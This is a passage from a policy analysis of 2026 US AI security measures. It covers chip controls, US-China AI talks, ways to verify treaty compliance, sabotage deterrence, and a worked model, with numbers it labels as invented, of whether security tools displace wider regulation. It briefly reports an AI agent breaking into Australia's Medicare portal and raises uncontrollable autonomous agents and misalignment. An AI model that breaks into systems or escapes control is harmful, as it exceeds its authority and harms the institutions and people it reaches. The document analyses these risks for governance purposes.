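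The United States also has to be able to lift a control before it can offer to do so in a negotiation. If Congress passed the AI Overwatch Act, the president could not offer China Blackwell-level chips while the Act's sales ban lasted. Even if he were free to offer them, he could trade them for something unrelated to AI safety. The AI talks take place within the trade negotiations, and when Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A deal that exchanged chips for soybean purchases would give up US leverage without making any AI system safer.

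### Mistrust and a separate supply chain

The remote-access rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, so Chinese officials were discussing shared AI risks with the head of a department that had just restricted their companies. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, as saying that the United States should address "the negative factors it has introduced". Foreign Minister Wang Yi had made a similar point a few days earlier, when he called for more AI cooperation and opposed treating everything as a security question, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026).

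Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, put the Chinese suspicion more precisely when he told the Global Times that the United States appeared to want the two countries to manage risks together while it kept its technological advantage. Bessent has said almost the same, arguing that American developers must keep their lead and that competition would not affect what the two presidents had agreed on military AI. Beijing may see this as a request to help keep China permanently behind the United States.

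The Global Times is a state-run newspaper, and Chinese officials have an interest in blaming the controls. Restrictions on technology also don't rule out agreements. The United States and its allies limited what they sold to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and the two superpowers still signed arms-control treaties. Three days after the Commerce Department issued the November rule, Xi met Trump and called for closer coordination on AI safety.

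The effect on monitoring may last longer than the mistrust. "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves," Trump said of the chips. American companies keep records of the chips they sell, but there is no American record of a Huawei chip installed in a Chinese data centre. Suppose China made a million chips a year, each as good as an H100, and American intelligence could estimate the number only to within 20%. The 200,000 chips it might miss would be enough for six secret clusters of the size in the earlier example.

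China was already seeking self-sufficiency in chips before 2022, so the controls sped up that effort but did not start it. Advanced chipmaking happens in a few very large factories, which inspectors could monitor if China let them in. The bargaining value of American chips will probably shrink as Chinese ones improve, so a government that wants to trade chips for inspections should try to do so soon.

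### Verifying compliance with hardware neither side fully trusts

Each party to a treaty could declare its large data centres and how many chips they held. Attestation would confirm the count, and signal-delay checks would show roughly where the chips were. Inspectors could then verify the operators' records of training runs and demand to see any undeclared site that appeared in satellite images.

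*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) concludes that much of the technology for verifying such agreements discreetly does not exist yet, but argues that physical access can often take its place. Two governments willing to admit each other's inspectors could therefore start without waiting for redesigned chips. However, an inspector inside a data centre may learn military or commercial secrets.

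*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches to detecting violations. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. If each approach had a 40% chance of detecting a violation and their failures were unrelated, at least one would detect it about 95% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because a well-hidden data centre could defeat several approaches at once.

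American officials can trust the secret key inside an Nvidia chip partly because Nvidia has to obey American law, which is also why Chinese officials may distrust it. Chinese officials would worry that the chip could leak information or let an American switch it off, and they questioned Nvidia about backdoors as early as 2025. They would also have to trust Nvidia chips' reports about American data centres, even though an American company had made the keys and might have kept copies. American inspectors would have the same doubts about Huawei's chips.

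Nuclear arms control has a similar problem. The country being inspected wants a measuring device that cannot reveal how its warheads work, and the inspectors want one that their hosts have not rigged. Random selection can help. Suppose the host supplies 20 supposedly identical devices, and the inspectors take apart 10 chosen at random and use the rest. The inspectors would have about a 96% chance of opening at least one rigged device if the host had rigged four, but only a 50% chance if it had rigged one.

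This works only if taking a device apart reveals the tampering. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, far too many to check one by one. A treaty would therefore do better with simple devices that engineers from both countries had built together. Such a device could sit on a network cable and record fingerprints of the data passing between chips. Inspectors would later compare these fingerprints with the operator's account of the training.

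The United States and China are more likely to accept a device that only monitors chips than one that can also stop them, because whoever held the keys could shut down the other country's AI systems during a crisis over Taiwan. The chip licences that Representative Foster proposes might help enforce American law, but they would also give China another reason to avoid the chips that American inspectors could count most easily.

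### The request to test models before the British

Secret testing makes it harder for governments, even allied ones, to agree on what counts as dangerous. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

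Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That aim is sensible because a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous to those who have not yet fixed them. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software and would have had to wait for a secret review to finish.

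The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the policy after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The next day, he announced that UK AISI would be able to test the latest models before release. When Bloomberg asked him how long this would last, he said a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. His caution is justified, because the administration had withdrawn and restored access within weeks.

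An ally that tests a model itself can catch mistakes in the American assessment. If it hears only that the model passed, it does not know what the testers looked for or what score they accepted. UK AISI also publishes some of its findings on whether models take harmful actions unprompted, and many of these depend on access from American developers. Other governments might have had to wait longer for these findings if the White House had kept its policy.

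The United States could share classified results with Britain, whose intelligence agencies have worked closely with the NSA for decades. India and Brazil have no comparable arrangement. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, predicted in June that American policy would create tiers of access to frontier models. It also predicted that partners in the inner circle would have to accept American technical standards and that countries outside it might lose opportunities. The September request partly supports this prediction, though it put even Britain behind American agencies, and the reversal shows that an ally can regain access by negotiating.

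LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants "a single set of global principles and standards" and plans to make this the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". Even if he changed his mind, China could hardly sign a treaty whose limits were set by a secret benchmark. The NSA could keep its own benchmark secret while diplomats negotiated a separate, public one.

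### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

If states cannot verify an agreement, they might still restrain each other through threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state appears to be seeking AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Each state knows that the others can do this, so none makes the attempt. The threat applies whether rivals fear that the state will dominate them or that it will lose control of its AI.

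The threat of sabotage would give governments a reason for restraint without a treaty. To make the strategy less dangerous, the proposal would have states agree in advance which responses are proportionate and build large data centres away from cities. Supporters can also point out that the threat exists whether or not anyone adopts the strategy.

Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that rivals may not be able to see when a state is close to superintelligence. An agency that counts chips and watches power stations could miss a breakthrough in algorithms. It could also raise false alarms. Suppose the chance of a bid for dominance is 2% a year, and a rival's intelligence service would detect 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. About 73% of its alarms would be false, and each one could lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed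 state.

Wildeford and Delaney (2025) object in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* that nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger and a more certain punishment than the threat of sabotaging AI projects. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves gradually, so no particular training run is an obvious trigger. Sabotage may only delay a project, and the victim can rebuild in a better-protected place. A state that expects sabotage may also rush to finish its project first.

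The security tools have conflicting effects on international coordination. Protecting model weights at the highest level would make both spying and sabotage harder, so rivals would see less and have less confidence in their threats. A treaty that listed every large data centre would help inspectors but also give saboteurs a list of targets, although satellites can already find most of them.

Deterrence also leaves the problem of control unsolved. Alexandr Wang, one of the three people who proposed it and now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity controlling a vastly more capable superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he called on AI researchers to leave the "default path". Even perfect deterrence would only give researchers more time to find a different path.

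### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun talks, a less dangerous approach. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue in New York in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) that the next round would take place in November. Bessent suggested that future talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The talks could therefore cover misalignment, which the White House order on testing does not mention.

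It is unclear whether the November round took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but by 4 December there was no public report that it had happened. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Subject | What officials have announced | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Agreed in September, to help calm serious incidents | When it starts, which incidents count and what each side must share |
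| Testing | Bessent expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release | Whether either side would change its rules as a result |
| Military AI | Bessent says the presidents agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI | What human involvement means in practice |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump announced them on 20 November | Their content, timing and enforcement |

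InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), which examined the White House announcement, is the source for the gaps in the first row. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described the exchange on testing in a speech before the summit.

The agreement on military AI could help prevent a catastrophe, but VOA notes that neither side included it in any written statement after the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who had ten seconds to approve each target would satisfy the agreement as Bessent described it. The agreement also concerns armed forces, so it would not restrict a company that put an untested model in charge of its own research.

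In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), legal scholar Gilad Abiri says he wants the United States and China to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This is a good subject for the talks, but the United States could not promise much now because its own pre-release testing is voluntary. The two governments also disagree about where wider rules should come from. China wants the United Nations to have a central role, while Trump opposes global regulation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

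The incident channel could be useful even if nothing else succeeds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an autonomous agent breaking into computers in either country. He added that both governments would first have to set up domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). But guidance that American agencies published that month describes such reporting as voluntary, and Congress has not required it by law. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia that an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare portal. If the agent had broken into a Chinese ministry's computers instead, American officials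 might have had nothing to report through the channel for most of that time.

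## Whether security tools prepare or displace wider governance

The security tools could make a law on incident reporting, and wider rules for developers, more likely by building up staff, data and political support. They could also make both less likely by letting officials say that the government already has the problem under control.

### How the tools could prepare the way

A regulator needs people who can test a model, a way to get access to it, and results from earlier models to compare it with. The voluntary testing programmes are acquiring all three. If Congress made reviews compulsory, testers would already know how long a review takes, and developers would already have procedures for handing over a model safely.

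A voluntary scheme may also become hard to refuse. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes the White House order as "Voluntary today, baseline tomorrow", because a scheme that most of an industry joins tends to become the standard of care. Companies that stay out then face informal pressure and may damage their reputations.

Security work can also win over politicians who dislike regulation. A Republican who opposes creating an AI regulator may vote to keep chips out of China, and then hear about other dangers in the same briefings. The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has two Democrats and a Republican as co-chairs. Lau and colleagues report that after an AI incident, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts, including those in the intelligence agencies, to find out what caused it and advise Congress.

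### How they could displace it

Officials can cite the tools as a reason not to legislate. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said that companies worried about their own models could simply stop, and that the government had enough tools for such problems and had used them before. 凤凰网科技's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026) relays these remarks from Business Insider. Later that month, President Trump said "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI", according to Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

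Classification can keep knowledge from the people writing laws. For example, a congressional aide cannot draft a sensible rule on propensity tests if she is not allowed to read the results. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* adds that outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA's benchmark responds to threats beyond those intelligence agencies prioritise.

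Treating AI as a contest with China also makes safety measures look like delays. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued against a moratorium and heavy regulation "because we'll lose the race to China", according to Axadle's *Trump promotes AI industry self-regulation at lunch with technology executives*.

Some critics think that treating AI as a national-security issue is itself dangerous. Political scientists call it securitisation when leaders present an issue as a threat to national survival and so gain more freedom to handle it outside ordinary politics. This is part of why Hickok objects to putting an intelligence agency in charge of testing. Biometric Update objects that the White House order makes national security, rather than civil rights or general accountability, the government's reason for dealing with developers. *Against racing to AGI* is more concerned that a policy of staying ahead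 makes rivals race harder. Adding misalignment to the NSA's benchmark would not satisfy these critics, because the tests would still be secret and the government would still be trying to win.

### A model with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much displacement would matter. Suppose catastrophic risk from AI starts at 100 points, and a general law on frontier developers would halve whatever risk remained. If the law has a 40% chance of passing, the expected risk without security tools is 80 points.

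Now suppose the tools remove 26.5 points of risk but make Congress less willing to act, so the law's chance of passing falls to 30%. The remaining risk is 73.5 points if the law fails and about 36.8 if it passes, so the expected risk is about 62.5. The tools have displaced some of the law's chance of passing but still left people safer overall. If they had instead raised that chance to 50%, the expected risk would be about 55.

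Tools that eliminated the law's chance of passing would have to remove more than 20 points of risk to leave matters better than before. These tools meet that threshold because they leave 73.5 points, which is less than 80. But the total hides large differences between the five routes to catastrophe. The next table divides the same 100 points among them, again with invented numbers.

| Route to catastrophe | Starting risk | Removed by the tools | No tools, law at 40% | Tools, law at 30% | Tools, no law |
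|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 30 | 12 | 24 | 15.3 | 18 |
| Theft by a hostile state | 20 | 10 | 16 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Misalignment | 25 | 2.5 | 20 | 19.1 | 22.5 |
| Recklessness or accident at a domestic developer | 15 | 1 | 12 | 11.9 | 14 |
| A race between states | 10 | 1 | 8 | 7.7 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 26.5 | 80 | 62.5 | 73.5 |

If the tools make the law impossible, the total risk falls, but the risk from misalignment rises from 20 points to 22.5, and the risks from domestic developers and from the race also rise. Displacement therefore matters most where the tools are weak, because the law would have provided most of the risk reduction there. Even with the law at 30%, if the tools remove less than about 6% of the risk on any route, that risk ends up higher than it would have been without them.

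Misalignment also makes up a larger share of the remaining risk, rising from 25% to about 31%. The calculation probably understates this problem because it assumes that the law would reduce every risk equally. A law written with misalignment in mind would reduce that risk more, so losing the law would leave more of it in place. The calculation also ignores timing, which matters because a law passed in 2030 cannot prevent a disaster in 2028.

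People disagree most about the 40%. Someone who thinks a general law never had a realistic chance will think the tools have little to displace.

### Bills that build on the security tools

The best evidence that security tools prepare for wider governance is the American AI Security Act, which would make the voluntary 30-day review compulsory. Its sponsor, Representative Gottheimer, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He could not easily have proposed a 30-day deadline if no agency had ever tested a frontier model.

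But a law that builds on a security tool can also copy its gaps, as this bill does by leaving out misalignment. A better chance of passing a law does not help much if the law covers only what the tools already cover. In the invented example, suppose the tools raised the chance of passing a law to 50%, but the law halved only the risks from misuse and theft. The expected risk would be 66.5 points, worse than the 62.5 points with a general law that has a 30% chance of passing.

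Another proposal, the Great American AI Act, would have built on CAISI. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that this draft, which preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have given the centre $100 million a year, ten times its current budget, and put it in charge of licensing the auditors who check developers. But CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, so some of the expertise that security officials now use came from a body that an earlier administration had set up for safety. This weakens the proposal as evidence that security tools prepare for wider governance.

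The halt to CAISI's public assessments is evidence against the view that security tools prepare for wider governance. CAISI's staff may be learning a great deal, but Congress and outside researchers can use little of what they learn.

Heavy-handed use of security powers might also create demand for a proper law. After the June directive, Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. By October it was privately promoting a bill under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. But CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic told Reuters the bill reflects a framework it had released earlier in the year, so the directive may have had little influence on the bill.

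### Chip bills advance while developer bills wait

Events in Congress at the end of 2026 appear to fit the view that security tools displace wider governance. By early December, leaders had cleared three chip bills for the defence authorisation act, which has passed every year for half a century, as Eastland notes. The FRONTIER Act was far behind. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Representative Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach a floor vote in December. On 1 December, he and his co-sponsor still had not agreed on the bill's text.

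Speaker Johnson's positions show the same contrast. He supported adding chip restrictions to the defence act, but in September he said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

This contrast does not show that the chip bills held the developer bills back. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, 14 months before the FRONTIER Act. Different committees handled the two bills, so neither displaced the other from a committee's agenda. Chip bills have also failed. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got the Gain AI Act removed from the defence bill. Lau and colleagues attribute part of the momentum in 2026 to a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset.

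Interest in regulating developers grew after the White House order of June 2026, which also counts against the view that security tools displace wider governance. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Senator Mark Warner, who may soon chair the Intelligence Committee, wants the civilian National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead model testing, according to Crowell & Moring. His proposal suggests that people who work on security do not always want security agencies in charge.

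But the order does not explain this interest either. Obernolte and Trahan released the draft behind the FRONTIER Act on 4 June, two days after President Trump signed the order, so they must have written most of it beforehand. The AI Kill Switch Act came two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Wiblin thinks this attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, did more than anything else to build support in Congress.

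The strongest opponents of a general law would probably oppose it even if the security tools did not exist. Biometric Update reports that Trump postponed the order's planned signing on 21 May because he did not want to impede the American lead over China. The order's scheme was voluntary, so he was very unlikely to sign a compulsory one. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, told companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. That argument relies on developers' own restraint, so it would apply equally without the security tools.

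Other sceptics take the dangers more seriously. When Wiblin interviewed Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the administration's AI Action Plan, he described Ball as someone who thinks AI may upend society but doubts most of the governance proposals made so far. A person with Ball's views would judge a bill on its design, regardless of what the NSA was testing.

The race argument has apparently not persuaded the public. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and only 2% think AI is advancing too slowly. If the argument displaces legislation, it does so mainly by influencing leaders.

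### The case for using must-pass bills

Wiblin argues in detail for using security measures and must-pass legislation to achieve wider governance. Trump would probably veto a strong standalone bill, so Wiblin wants Congress to use the powers it already has. It could pass popular measures, such as protecting model weights and tightening chip controls, which he thinks would also strengthen the American position in any treaty talks with China. It could add proper funding for the government's testing centre to a bill the president can hardly veto. Senators could hold up nominees with poor judgement on AI. Committees could make company staff testify under oath about which models they are training and how much compute they use, which would give Congress some of the information that a reporting law would provide.

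The must-pass route has some historical support. When Trump vetoed the annual defence act in December 2020, Congress overrode the veto within ten days. But the Gain AI Act shows that a company and the White House can remove a provision before the final vote, in private negotiations where its supporters have less chance to defend it.

Wiblin does not claim these methods would be enough. He wants to slow development while models are around human level, but he sees no supermajority in Congress for rules strong enough to do that. He expects getting one would take another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack, and he urges people to draft good legislation before it comes. On this view, security measures are useful partly because they leave trained staff and tested procedures that Congress can use in the weeks after a disaster.

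In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former member of Congress argues that Congress should leave the chip bills out of this year's must-pass defence act. He cites the 1998 defence act, which he voted for and which put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American controls.

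His example shows how long a mistake in a defence act can last, although it does not settle whether chip controls are a good idea, since satellites and AI chips are different markets. Congress did not allow the satellites off the munitions list until the defence act for fiscal 2013, 14 years later. A compulsory review that tested only for hacking and weapons might last just as long, while the models it was written for became obsolete within months. It is safer to put money for testers in a must-pass bill than a fixed list of hazards, because the staff can turn to misalignment later without a new law.

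### Evidence that would separate preparation from displacement

Researchers could compare members of Congress who worked on the chip bills with similar members of the same party who did not. The comparison needs to be within parties because the new Democratic majority will probably sponsor more AI bills in any case. If security work prepares the way for wider rules, members who worked on the chip bills should become more likely to sponsor rules for developers. If it displaces wider rules, they should become less likely to do so and should cite the chip measures as the reason. Votes on the whole defence act would be weak evidence, because members support it for many other reasons.

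The testing programmes will also provide evidence. Preparation would be more plausible if the NSA added unprompted behaviour to its benchmark, the testing centre resumed publishing, or Congress received an unclassified summary of the results. If several more years of testing produced nothing anyone outside the security agencies could use, displacement would be the better explanation, even if officials never said they opposed a law.

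The response to another serious incident would probably best show whether security tools prepare for wider governance or displace it. Congress might pass compulsory rules that relied on the government's testers and used its October definition of a "control incident", which would be strong evidence that the tools had prepared for wider governance. Officials might instead say that the government already had enough tools, as Kratsios did two months after the Hugging Face attack, which would suggest displacement.
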